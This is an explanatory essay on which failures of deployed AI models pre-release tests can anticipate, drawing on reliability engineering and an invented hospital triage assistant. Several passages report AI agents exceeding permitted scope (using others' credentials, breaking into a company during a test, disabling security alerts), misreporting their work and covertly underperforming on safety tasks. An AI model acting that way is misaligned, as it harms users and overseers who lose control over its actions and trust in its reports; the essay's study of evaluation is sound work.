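# Which failures of deployed AI models can be anticipated by testing before release

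## How deployed models fail over time

A deployed model is an AI model in regular service, such as a classifier that scores loan applications or a language model behind a chat window. Its makers normally run pre-deployment evaluations, which are tests done before the model is released or before a changed version goes live. Monitoring means measuring the system while it is in service. How much a pre-deployment evaluation can predict depends a good deal on how failures arise over time. Some appear suddenly after a change, while others build up over months in an unchanged system or grow with the amount of work the system has done.

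In this invented example, a hospital's emergency department uses a triage assistant. A model reads the nurse's note and the patient's age, temperature and pulse, and proposes a priority from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait). The surrounding software saves nurses' corrections in a memory file and pastes the whole file into every request. At release, the assistant proposes the wrong priority for 6 patients in 100.

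A sudden failure is a breakdown or drop in quality with no measurable decline before it. Suppose an engineer installs an update on Tuesday night that sends temperatures in Fahrenheit to a model trained on Celsius. By Wednesday morning, 40 in 100 of the assistant's proposals are wrong. Its work was not getting worse before the update, so nobody watching it on Tuesday could have seen a decline.

After the engineer reverses the update, the number of wrong proposals still rises from 6 to 11 in 100 over the next two years. The patients have grown older, and wound infections that could once wait now often resist the usual antibiotics. A newly installed copy of the assistant does no better than the old one. This slow loss of quality in an unchanged deployed system is called gradual decay.

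The memory file causes another kind of failure, called a wear-out failure, which becomes more likely with accumulated use, running time or stored state. Every correction adds a line to the file, and after about ten weeks of use the file is so long that the software cuts off the end of the nurse's note to make room for it. Errors then rise week by week until someone empties the file. After that, they fall back and the file starts to fill again.

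Gradual decay and wear-out can look the same on a chart of errors. Replacing the model with a fresh copy distinguishes them, because it fixes wear-out, at least for ten weeks, but has no effect on decay.

### What reliability engineers mean by the words

All three terms come from reliability engineering, the study of how long equipment works and how it stops working. The field's standard dictionary is the multilingual *International Electrotechnical Vocabulary*, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body for electrical technology, publishes in numbered parts. Part 191 (1990) covered dependability, and Part 192 (2015) replaced it.

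The Institute of Industrial and Systems Engineers' glossary *Z94.16* defines a sudden failure (entry 191-04-10) as one "that could not be anticipated by prior examination" and a gradual failure (191-04-11) as one "due to a gradual change with time of given characteristics of an item". According to a note on the second entry, people may be able to anticipate a gradual failure through examination or monitoring, and can sometimes avoid it through preventive maintenance. A wear-out failure (191-04-09) becomes more likely over time because of processes inherent in the item.

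The definition of "sudden" therefore depends directly on whether a failure could be anticipated, while the definition of "gradual" depends mainly on the course of the change and only secondarily on anticipation. This makes it difficult to use these definitions to study which AI failures a test can anticipate. If a sudden failure is by definition one that no examination could anticipate, then no test can anticipate a sudden failure, whatever the evidence. Yet an engineer who had run ten old cases through the updated triage assistant on Tuesday afternoon would have found the temperature mistake. On a strict reading of the IISE wording, Wednesday's failure was therefore not sudden, although the nurses would probably say it was.

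The glossary of the textbook *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* describes a sudden failure as "not anticipated and no prior degradation". For AI systems, the second condition is the useful one, because an operator can check the record for earlier degradation. That condition does not settle whether a test could have caught the failure, which has to be judged case by case.

Whether a failure seems to come without decline depends on who is looking and with what tools. In their 1978 study of aircraft maintenance, Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines described certain jet engines whose turbine blades work loose in their mounts some time before they break away. An engine with loose blades runs normally, so the crew gets no warning, but a mechanic who slowly turns the turbine by hand and feels the blades with a probe finds the looseness well in advance. Nowlan and Heap called such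 a sign a "potential failure", meaning an identifiable physical condition which shows that the loss of function is near. The triage assistant has a similar early sign. A nurse notices nothing until the software starts cutting off notes, but an engineer who plots the length of the memory file can predict the week in which that will happen.

The definition of wear-out changed between the two editions. Electropedia's *wear-out failure* (2015), in the online edition of the IEC's vocabulary, defines it as "failure due to cumulative deterioration caused by the stresses imposed in use", and a note ties the rising probability of failure to operating time, number of operations or applications of stress. Another entry, Electropedia's *ageing failure* (2015), covers failures that become more likely with calendar time. According to both entries, the two can be hard to tell apart. The distinction is often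 easier to draw for software than for metal. The memory file grows with the number of corrections, so it does not grow in a week when the department is closed, although the patient population keeps changing. Gradual decay therefore follows the calendar, but it is not ageing in the IEC's sense, which requires the item itself to deteriorate.

Part 192 of Electropedia defines "failure" as "loss of ability to perform as required". A later entry from another part, *failure* (2020), defines it as the termination of an ability and notes that the concept does not apply to items consisting of software only. The entry gives no reason, but a plausible one is that software can perform badly without having lost any ability. A triage model that could never handle snakebites loses nothing when the first snakebite patient arrives. It had a latent defect, a flaw present at release that shows only when a triggering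 input arrives. *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk* instead defines failure as non-conformance to defined performance criteria, which fits software better, and adds that the term is meaningless without a performance specification.

For an AI system, a failure is an output or action that breaks a requirement stated in advance. Stating the requirement in advance matters because organizations may otherwise classify the same event differently. Nowlan and Heap observed that one airline would count an engine removed for loose blades as a failure, while another would record the same removal as precautionary and report no failure. Two hospitals using the same triage assistant could differ just as widely if one counted every wrong priority and the other counted only those that left a patient waiting too long.

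### The failure rate and the bathtub curve

To say that something becomes more likely to fail with age, one needs a measure of how likely it is to fail at each age. Let S(t) be the share of items that survive beyond age t, and f(t) the density of failures at age t, meaning the share of all the original items that fail per unit of time around that age. The failure rate at age t, which statisticians also call the hazard, is

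h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Dividing by S(t) restricts the calculation to items that are still working at age t. Over a short interval Δ, h(t)·Δ is approximately the chance that such an item fails before age t + Δ.

Nowlan and Heap calculated the risk of failure at a given age for a Boeing 737 jet engine, using United Airlines records from 1974. Of the engines that entered service, 69.2 percent survived to 1,000 hours and 5.3 percent failed between 1,000 and 1,200 hours. An engine that had reached 1,000 hours therefore had a 7.7 percent chance (0.053 / 0.692) of failing in the next 200.

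An overall average failure rate doesn't show how the risk of failure changes with age. IISE defines the failure rate as the number of failures per unit of life, which may be measured in hours, cycles, miles or events. For an AI system, the natural units are requests, conversational turns, steps of a task or hours of running. Nowlan and Heap followed a batch of 50 new engines for 2,000 hours, and 21 failed within 76,076 hours of total operation, an average of one failure per 3,622 hours. The engines that failed did so at an average age of 861 hours. Neither figure shows whether an old engine is more likely to fail than a new one.

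A formula named after the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull covers the main possibilities with two parameters:

h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1)

Here λ is a scale parameter, in the same unit as age, and k is a shape parameter. The share of items that survives beyond age t is S(t) = exp[−(t/λ)^k], so 37 percent survive to age λ whatever the value of k. The failure rate is proportional to age raised to the power k − 1, so it falls with age if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. If k is 1, the rate is 1/λ at every age, and an old item is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. With λ set at 1,000 hours, the failures per 1,000 hours are as follows.

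| Shape k | Age 100 hours | Age 1,000 hours | Age 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 3.00 | 12.00 |

The bathtub curve combines these shapes in sequence: the failure rate falls as early defects come to light ("infant mortality"), stays flat while failures occur by chance, and rises at the end as parts wear out. Electropedia's *wear-out failure period* (2015) describes the last stage as the interval in which the failure rate "increases significantly with time", where what counts as significant depends on the application.

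No single Weibull curve is bathtub-shaped, since each one only falls, stays level or rises. The bathtub shape appears when several independent causes of failure act on the same item. The item survives only if it escapes all of them, so the survival probabilities multiply and the failure rates add: h(t) = h₁(t) + h₂(t) + h₃(t). Without the cause whose k is above 1, the failure rate would not rise late in the item's life. Whether a given product follows the bathtub curve therefore depends on which causes are present, which is an empirical question.

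The failure rate at the start of the bathtub curve can fall even when no individual item becomes more reliable. Suppose a tenth of a batch is flawed and fails at a rate of 10 per 1,000 hours, the rest fail at 0.1, and neither rate changes with age. The overall rate starts at 1.09 per 1,000 hours. After 500 hours, nearly all the flawed units have failed, and the rate among the survivors is about 0.11.

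### How general is the bathtub?

Airlines once assumed that equipment wore out with age, so they overhauled it at fixed ages. In 1961 a joint task force of the airlines and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, concluded that reliability was not necessarily connected to the timing of overhauls, according to Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*. United Airlines meanwhile plotted failure rate against age for its aircraft components over a period of years, to check that longer intervals between overhauls did no harm. Nowlan and Heap sorted the curves into six patterns.

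| Pattern | Failure rate with age | Share of components |
|---|---|---|
| A | High at first, then level or slowly rising, then marked wear-out (the bathtub) | 4% |
| B | Level or slowly rising, then marked wear-out | 2% |
| C | Slowly rising, with no clear wear-out age | 5% |
| D | Low when new, quick rise to a constant level | 7% |
| E | Constant at all ages | 14% |
| F | High at first, then constant or very slowly rising | 68% |

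Only 6 percent of the components in Nowlan and Heap's table showed pronounced wear-out, and only 4 percent followed a bathtub curve. Eighty-nine percent had no wear-out zone. People often misquote these figures. Accendo Reliability's *How To Manage Each Failure Pattern With An Effective Maintenance Strategy*, for instance, presents them as shares of failures. They are shares of components, so a component that fails once in ten years counts as much as one that fails every month.

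Their explanation is based on complexity. A tyre or a brake pad has one dominant way to fail, so its failures cluster around a typical age. A whole engine can fail in dozens of ways, each with its own typical age, so its failures are spread across the whole range of ages and retiring old units achieves little. WBDG, a guide to the design and upkeep of buildings, quotes Nowlan and Heap's conclusion that a policy based only on a maximum operating age would have little or no effect on the failure rate, whatever the limit.

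The 737 engine's failure rate rose with age. In the last 200 hours before an overhaul limit, the chance of failure was 7.5 percent with a limit of 1,000 hours and 11.4 percent with a limit of 2,000. But the overall rate differed little between the two limits, at 0.37 and 0.42 failures per 1,000 hours, because so many engines never reached the riskier ages. Overhaul can even do harm, since it returns a stable unit to the start of its infant mortality period.

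The study covers only one airline's equipment, under that airline's maintenance, half a century ago. If mechanics remove every unit at 1,000 hours, nobody can tell from the records what would have happened at 3,000, so some of the missing wear-out may lie beyond the ages that the parts reached. The percentages can't be used to predict how AI systems fail, but the practice of plotting failures against age before assuming any shape for the curve still applies. So does the finding that when people did this for complex equipment, the shape they expected was rare.

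### The model and the system around it

The weights of a trained model are numbers in a file, and running the model does not alter them. Given the same input, the same software and the same random draws, the triage model computes on its millionth request what it computed on its first. Nothing accumulates and nothing deteriorates. If the patients of year two resembled the patients in the release test, and everything around the model stayed put, its failure rate would be flat, the case k = 1. (Some operators go on training a model while it is in service. Each round of training then produces a changed version, and the question starts afresh.)

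The hospital installed an assistant, and the model is only one component of it. The IEC defines an "item", the thing whose failures are counted, as any part, device, subsystem or system that can be considered individually. An item can consist of hardware, software or both, and in particular cases can include people. The analyst chooses the item's boundary. The weights alone cannot wear out, but if the item is the whole assistant, it wears out in ten weeks. People who disagree about whether "AI models degrade" have often chosen different boundaries.

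A deployed system can change while the model's weights stay fixed. Engineers or suppliers may change the surrounding software, including the instructions that precede each request, the code that fetches patient records, and the outside services that the assistant calls, and a supplier may do so without telling anyone. Stored data builds up in memory files, conversation histories, caches and logs, and there is evidence that both ordinary software and AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) get worse with continued use. Chips also wear out, and a faulty one can corrupt a calculation without stopping it. A nurse who has seen five hundred sensible proposals in a row may no longer read the next one closely, and if the nurse's check is part of the system, the system has got worse.

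According to a note in Electropedia's definition of *degradation* (2015), failures of a system's parts may degrade the system as a whole. The triage assistant, for example, would still propose priorities if its thermometer feed broke, but they would be worse.

Applying the mathematics of reliability engineering to AI systems requires care because their failures recur. An engine that fails leaves service, but an assistant that misjudges one patient goes on to the next. Reliability engineers use "failure rate" for items that are not repaired and "failure intensity" for items that return to work. For a deployed model, the practical quantity is the expected number of failures per request, turn, step or hour at a given age.

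A deployed system has several ages at once. It may be three days since its last update, two years since the end of its training data and nine weeks since anyone emptied its memory file. Errors from a bad update depend on the time since that update, decay depends on the age of the training data, and wear-out depends on the age of the stored state. Plotting errors against the wrong age can hide a strong trend. If a hospital's wards empty their assistants' memory files on different dates, a plot of all errors by calendar date will look flat even though each assistant's errors climb for ten weeks after its file is emptied.

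Models also differ from engines in that every copy has the same weights and therefore the same defects. The failure rate of a batch of engines falls partly because the weak units fail first and drop out. Copies of a model can't be weeded out this way. If a thousand hospitals used the triage model, it would misjudge the snakebite at all of them. If the failure rate of an AI product falls after launch, the more likely reasons are that engineers have repaired the defects users ran into or that users have learned to avoid them.

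### When the data change

Changes in the data have been studied more than any other change around a fixed model, and they cause most of the measured decay in real models. They are usually called "drift", which can mislead readers who know the term from measuring instruments. Electropedia's *drift* (2001) describes a change in an instrument's reading when the quantity it measures has not changed, whereas a deployed model stays the same while the data change.

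Let x stand for the input, here the nurse's note and the vital signs, and y for the right answer, here the priority that the patient ought to have. The data that the model meets at time t follow a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

Distribution drift is any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs x and correct answers y, compared with the data on which engineers built or tested the model. The joint distribution is the product of P(x), which is how often each kind of input arrives, and P(y|x), which is the probability that each answer is correct given the input. When a neighbouring clinic closes and its patients start coming to the hospital, the hospital's data drift, whether the change is in P(x), P(y|x) or both.

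In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For example, the population of triage patients gets older, but a given set of symptoms at a given age still calls for the same priority. In concept drift, P(y|x) changes, so the right answer for the same input changes. For example, as resistant bacteria spread, a wound infection with a mild fever goes from meriting priority 4 to meriting priority 2, even if the note and vital signs are identical to those of a patient from two years earlier.

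The two affect the error rate through different terms. If e(x) is the chance that the model's answer to input x is wrong, the overall error rate is the sum of P(x)·e(x) over all inputs. Suppose the triage model errs on 5 percent of patients under 70 and 10 percent of older ones. At release, a fifth of the patients are over 70, so the error rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percent. When the older group reaches half of all patients, the rate rises to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5 percent, although the error rate within each group is unchanged. The remaining 3.5 points of the rise to 11 percent come from the infections, for which e(x) itself has increased because the model still gives answers that are no longer correct.

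Covariate shift does not always raise the error rate. If the patients had become younger, the rate would have fallen. If the release test had reported errors by age group, the hospital could have calculated the 7.5 percent from a population forecast before the older patients came. That calculation is sound only for inputs like those in the test, because nobody has measured e(x) for kinds of patients who never appeared there. Concept drift is harder to foresee, because even a large collection of old records contains only the old answers. It is also harder to notice in service, because the inputs can look ordinary while it happens.

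Drift can cause gradual or sudden failures. Drug resistance spreads over years, so the assistant's performance declines gradually. But if the hospital adopts new rules on chest pain that take effect on a Monday, the right answer for the same patient changes that day, which is concept drift, and the assistant's error rate jumps even though nobody has changed the assistant.

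## Sorting expected failures by what a test can reveal

Someone designing tests for a deployed system starts with a list of the failures they expect. Each entry should give a cause, a trigger and the requirement that the failure would break. For the triage assistant, one entry might be that it proposes priority 4 for a patient who is bleeding internally. The patient takes a heart drug that keeps the pulse from rising, and the model treats a normal pulse as reassuring. An entry like "The model may be inaccurate" isn't useful, because nobody could tell from it which patients to include in the test.

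Published schemes can help fill the list. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, group the influences on an AI system's reliability into the operating environment, the data and the model. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, sorts a deployed language model's failures by layer, from the weights and the servers to the staff's operating procedures, so that each failure reaches the team able to fix it. A test plan needs a different grouping. Bajaj's "model drift" class, for example, contains a supplier's unannounced update, a shift in the inputs, and a context window (the amount of text a language model can take in at once) that fills up. An operator can often work out before release when the window will fill, but not when a supplier will make an unannounced change to the model.

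### Four meanings of "anticipate"

A person who claims to have anticipated a failure may have named it, by describing the failure and its trigger before it happens in service. They may have estimated its rate in service, or dated its onset by stating the model's age or the calendar date at which the failures will begin or their rate will pass a set limit. Or they may have bounded its harm, by stating a limit that the damage will not exceed even if the failure happens.

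Deliberate searches for failures often identify kinds of failure without showing how common they are. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company uses "auditor agents", AI models with a large computing budget, to provoke misbehaviour in another model. The agents change the task, observe the response and adjust their next attempt. OpenAI used them to catch models using other people's credentials to finish a task, and making up replacement records without telling the user. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* points out that the results of such a search depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and don't show how often the problem occurs in real use.

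A test can also measure how often a model fails without identifying the kinds of failure. If the hospital runs the assistant on 2,000 old cases and counts 120 wrong priorities, it can expect about 6 errors per 100 cases in service, as long as the patients stay similar. But it won't know which kinds of patient the assistant gets wrong, or why, until somebody reads through the 120 cases.

Some tests can only compare how often models fail. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, a language model it released in September 2026. Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. A customer cannot work out from that ratio how many failures to expect in a thousand tasks. In a separate study, OpenAI found that models with a strong tendency to reason about the test itself respected warnings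 more often in real use than in comparable test cases. The test therefore overstated how often those models would ignore warnings, but models that scored better on it still tended to do better in real use.

An engineer can calculate, without running the triage assistant, when its memory file will get too long. Suppose each request has room for 8,000 words. The fixed instructions take up 600 and the longest nurse's note takes up 400, which leaves 7,000 for corrections. If nurses make five corrections a day of 20 words each, the file reaches the limit after 70 days. The calculation doesn't show how many patients will then get the wrong priority, because that depends on what nurses tend to write at the end of their notes.

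It may be possible to limit the harm from a failure without knowing what the failure is. The hospital could add a fixed rule that gives priority 1 or 2 to anyone with a pulse above 130, whatever the model proposes. Testers can give the rule thousands of absurd proposals and check that every such patient still gets priority 1 or 2. The limit then holds even for failures that nobody has thought of, but it covers only patients with a fast pulse, so it doesn't protect the bleeding patient on the heart drug.

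### Three questions for each failure

For each failure on the list, the tester asks:

1. Is the cause already in the version under test?
2. Do the test inputs contain the trigger?
3. Does the test reproduce the running time and history of real use?

The version under test includes everything that will go into service: the weights, the software around them, the standing instructions and the outside services, as they are on the day of the test. If the cause of a failure isn't present in that version, testing it for longer will not reveal the failure. The tester can wait until the cause appears and test the changed version, or simulate the cause, for example by feeding the system temperatures in the wrong unit.

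If the cause is there but the inputs lack the trigger, the system passes and the defect stays latent. A tester who suspects a particular trigger can write it into the inputs, which is enough to name the failure. Estimating the rate takes a second number:

failures per request = (share of requests with the trigger) × (chance of failure when the trigger is present)

Suppose the assistant misjudges 20 of 50 invented patients who are bleeding internally and take the heart drug, so the chance of failure is 0.4. If 30 such patients arrive each year, the hospital should expect 12 failures a year. The figure of 30 has to come from hospital records, because a test on invented patients can't show how many real ones will arrive.

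Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much a model's failure rate can depend on the conditions that trigger the failure. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a rate of 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0 percent for Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, also looked for attacks beyond the permitted scope, but in its own simulated environments. There Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The behaviour became much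 rarer when AISI told the model that anything not specifically listed was out of scope. Both 0 and 29.2 percent are failure rates under particular conditions, so estimating the rate in service also requires knowing how often those conditions arise there.

If every test run starts with an empty memory file, the test measures the failure rate of a new assistant, no matter how many runs there are. To show when a failure that depends on the assistant's age begins, a test has to reach that age, either by running long enough or by starting from a state produced by real use.

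The table below gives the most that a well-designed test can deliver for each class of failure.

| Failure class | Name it? | Estimate its rate? | Date its onset? | Bound its harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent defect | Yes, if the inputs contain the trigger | Yes, if the tester knows how often the trigger occurs in service | No, it appears whenever the trigger does | Partly, by testing limits on what the system can do |
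| Faulty change to the system | Yes, by testing the changed version | Yes, on realistic inputs | Yes, if the operator controls the installation | Yes, by giving the change to few users at first |
| Outside shock | Only its general type, from invented scenarios | No | No | Partly, by rehearsing a fallback |
| Gradual decay | Its general type, seldom the particular errors | Roughly, from older data | Roughly, if the past pace continues | Partly, by setting a date for the next test |
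| Wear-out failure | Yes, if the test reaches the right age | Yes, for the ages it covers | Yes, in units of use | Yes, by clearing stored state early |

### Five hard cases

Suppose a chat assistant gives dangerous advice about combining two medicines in one conversation out of 200,000. The cause is in the weights on the day of release, so testers could in principle find it. But a random sample of 5,000 conversations would miss it about 98 times in 100, and only a search aimed at medicines is likely to find it. At 10,000 conversations a day, users will encounter it about once every 20 days. The first complaint looks like a sudden failure to the operator, although the failure rate has been the same since release. No test can predict the day of that complaint, and a test of the model alone cannot determine how much harm will result, because that depends on what the user does with the advice.

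Whether a test can reveal a faulty update depends on when the test is run. When the hospital first tested its triage assistant, the software that would later send temperatures in Fahrenheit did not exist. By Tuesday afternoon it did, and a test on ten old cases would have revealed the failure and given a rough idea of its rate. The engineers also choose when to install an update, and therefore when the failure begins. They can limit the harm with a canary release, which gives a change to a small share of users first. The hospital can do none of this if a supplier makes the change unannounced. The supplier could still have tested it, so whether a failure could have been anticipated can depend on who would have run the test.

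A pandemic brings two kinds of error. The first comes from weaknesses the assistant already had at release. If it is weak on coughs and fevers, it will make more mistakes when half the patients have them. Testers could have measured that weakness and calculated the effect of ten times as many coughing patients. The second comes from the new disease itself. Patients who look mildly ill may need urgent care, and before the outbreak nobody knows this, including the doctors who mark the test. Testers can invent a disease and see what the assistant proposes, which shows a type of failure that could occur but not how often or when. To limit the harm, they can have staff practise switching the assistant off and going back to triage on paper.

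Slowly ageing knowledge is an awkward case because it ages slowly only on average. If a language model answers questions about taxes and benefits, each answer goes out of date on the day a rule changes, but thousands of rules change on different days, so the overall error rate rises gradually. The tester can't test the model on rules that don't exist yet, but can run a backtest, which takes a model whose training data stop two years ago and scores it on questions from the period since. The result gives a rate of decline and a rough date for retraining, provided that the next two years resemble the last two. It doesn't reveal which rules will change, but governments often announce tax rates months ahead, so the tester can sometimes know when specific answers will go out of date.

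An agent that keeps notes on a long project can pass every short test and still fail in its second month. The cause is in the software from the start, perhaps a rule that drops the oldest notes when space runs out, but it produces a failure only once the notes are long enough. A test must reproduce the accumulated notes to reveal the failure. A soak test, which runs the system continuously for as long as it would run in service or longer, can identify the failure, show when it starts and measure how the rate rises. Starting the agent with full notes is quicker, but if testers pad the notes with random text, they will see only what happens when space runs out. Real notes also accumulate mistakes and contradictions, which may cause trouble well before the notes are full.

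### Why speed is a poor guide

Whether a test could have foreseen a failure depends on whether the cause sits in something the tester can run before the users do, not on how quickly the failure does damage. The faulty update and the pandemic can both strike within days. Ten old cases would have exposed the update, but no collection of old cases could have included the new disease. The agent's notes and the resistant wound infections from the earlier example both take weeks or months to do damage. An engineer can calculate when the notes will fill up, but at release nobody had records of how urgent the infections would become.

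How quickly a failure appears also depends on what one measures. The same cause can make a single tax answer wrong overnight and lower the average accuracy of all tax answers over years.

A slow failure gives the operator more time to detect it through monitoring, and several months of figures may be enough to predict when it will happen. But before release, the only trend available comes from older data, and that trend will continue after release only if its causes persist.

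The vocabulary of reliability engineering makes the mistake easier to make. The IISE defines a sudden failure as one that nobody can foresee, so saying that sudden failures can't be foreseen gives a tester no information. Applying the claim to failures that merely happen fast changes the meaning of "sudden" and makes the claim false, because some fast failures can be foreseen.

### When the cause comes to light only afterwards

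This procedure only works for causes that someone has already thought of. OpenAI describes an agent that was told not to send Slack messages and disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them. A test for this is easy to write now, but beforehand the instruction was one of countless that an agent might misread. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI on another defect, which researchers first noticed while working with the model and then measured with a test built for it.

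Operators may not know about a failure even after it has begun. Bajaj classified 36 incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and other public sources, and counted 53 percent as silent, meaning they surfaced only through an audit, a user's complaint or a manual review, typically weeks to months later. This is one researcher's classification of incidents that eventually became public, so it doesn't measure the share of all failures that go unnoticed. Still, it makes it hard to believe that operators usually know the causes in advance.

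The objection is strong against naming failures in advance but weaker against the other kinds of anticipation. A random sample of real requests includes failures whose causes nobody understands, so it helps measure their combined rate. The rule about a fast pulse limits harm whatever the cause. A tester can also often say in general terms where a failure would arise by asking what will change after the test. If the software, the suppliers' services and the stored data will all stay the same, an unknown defect must already be in the tested version or come from the outside world.

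After an incident, the same questions can be used to find what to fix in the test plan. Bajaj separates failures that a known but missing measurement would have caught from failures that no measurement of the available signals could reveal. A review of the release test can make a similar distinction. If the cause was in the tested version and only the trigger was missing, the remedy is a new test case. OpenAI's evaluation after the Hugging Face break-in is an example, but AISI's results for the same model are a reason not to assume that one new case covers every way a model can go out of scope. If a later change introduced the cause, more cases in the release test would not have helped, and the hospital needs a test at the time of the change.

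### Forecasts that stop a release

A worrying test result amounts to a forecast that a version of the model will fail in a particular way if the developer releases it. If the developer holds that version back, nobody can check the forecast.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* explains that internal tests had found the model worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even where this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in LBC's *OpenAI scraps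 rollout of latest model amid safety concerns* that the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on reporting its work.

Testing revealed two failures, and the model did worse than its predecessor on both. The press accounts don't include estimates of how often ordinary users would encounter these failures or the most harm they could cause. OpenAI didn't need those estimates to decide, since it only had to judge that the model fell short of its standard, but outsiders can't tell from the press accounts whether that standard was too strict.

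Later events have not settled the matter. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), but one version's behaviour in service does not test another. The new model may still show how much one of the faults matters in practice. According to passages from its system card, the developer's report on its safety tests, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it is similar to GPT-6 Astra on most evaluations of whether it does what people intend, but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. By contrast, OpenAI found before releasing GPT-5.6 that it was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent, and released it with safeguards, so experience in service could count for or against that forecast.

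Stopped releases also leave a gap in a developer's record. Suppose a company tests 20 versions, stops 5 and releases 15, of which 2 fail badly. It knows that 2 of its 15 reassuring forecasts were wrong, but it can't tell how many of its 5 alarming ones were, because those versions were never released. A bank has the same problem with loan applicants it turned down, since it never learns whether they would have repaid.

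A developer can partly check how a shelved version would have behaved after release. Staff can keep using it under supervision, although OpenAI cautions that internal use reflects its researchers' own workflows and may not carry over to other settings. The developer can also compare its released models' test scores with their behaviour in service, and assume that the same relation would have held for the shelved version. That assumption is weakest when the shelved version scored worse than any model the company has released.

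## Estimating how often existing defects will show

A latent defect in an unchanged model appears at a steady rate as long as people keep using the model in the same way. Suppose a chat assistant gives a million replies a day, and one reply in 10,000, at random, contains a serious mistake. There will be about 100 bad replies a day, and between 80 and 120 on 19 days out of 20, though nobody can predict who will get them. The rate is hard to measure before release when the failure is rare.

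### What a clean test proves

If an assistant fails each test independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. An assistant that fails on average once in 10,000 replies has a 37 percent chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure.

To find how high the rate could plausibly be after a clean test, set that chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

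(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line approximates ln(1 − p) as −p, which is very close when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, more than 95 in 100 tests of this size would produce at least one failure, so 3/n is a 95 percent upper bound on the rate.

With 10,000 clean trials, the bound on the failure rate is 0.03 percent, which allows up to 300 failures a day in a system that sends a million replies a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same arithmetic to show that a test of 100,000 samples has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one instance of an event whose true rate is about 0.003 percent.

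One failure in n trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. If one trial in 10,000 fails and the developer fixes the cause, the other 9,999 don't count as clean trials of the new version, because they tested the old one.

The rule also depends on the trials being independent and representative. If testers make 10,000 inputs by rewording 100 scripts, they may have little more than 100 independent trials, for which the bound is 3 percent. Making the trials representative is usually harder. In the test in which Astra never went beyond its permitted target, the testers planted two decoy services next to unusually hard hacking problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't establish how the model would behave elsewhere. More runs of the same test would lower the bound only for those two decoys.

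Finally, the estimate depends on graders noticing the failures. If they catch only 60 percent of them, 10,000 trials in which they find none could still have a true failure rate as high as 3/(0.6 × 10,000), or 0.05 percent.

### Why testing can't establish very low rates

The same formula gives the number of clean trials needed to support a given claim. To show that the assistant fails less than once a day at a million replies a day, testers need three million clean trials. To show that it fails less than once a year, they need 1.1 billion. In general, supporting a claim of less than one failure in a given period takes three such periods of clean use. Showing that a machine fails less than once in a billion hours therefore takes three billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

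Testers can save time by running identical copies of a model in parallel, but they must still pay for a billion replies and find a billion inputs that resemble real use. Grading is also difficult, because a grader that wrongly flags one good reply in 100,000 would produce 10,000 false alarms in a billion trials. People would have to review them to find out whether any flagged reply was a real failure.

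A clean record also says less about the future than one might hope. Take a tester who starts with no opinion about p and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, Bayes' rule gives p the density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. Averaging the chance of another m clean trials, (1 − p)^m, over that density gives

P(next m trials are clean) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If m equals n, the probability is about one half. An assistant that has completed 10,000 trials without a failure has roughly an even chance of completing the next 10,000 without one, and about a 1 percent chance of getting through a first day of a million replies without one. A tester with good reasons to expect a low failure rate can start from a more favourable assumption, but much of the resulting confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the test.

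### Extrapolating from near misses

Each trial so far has counted only as a pass or a fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the passes. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query may get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its "elicitation probability". A query with a chance of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly pass a single trial, but it is much more likely to fail than a query with a chance of 1 in a billion.

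Their method looks at how the worst queries get worse as the number of queries grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They found that it tends to follow a power law,

−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−s)

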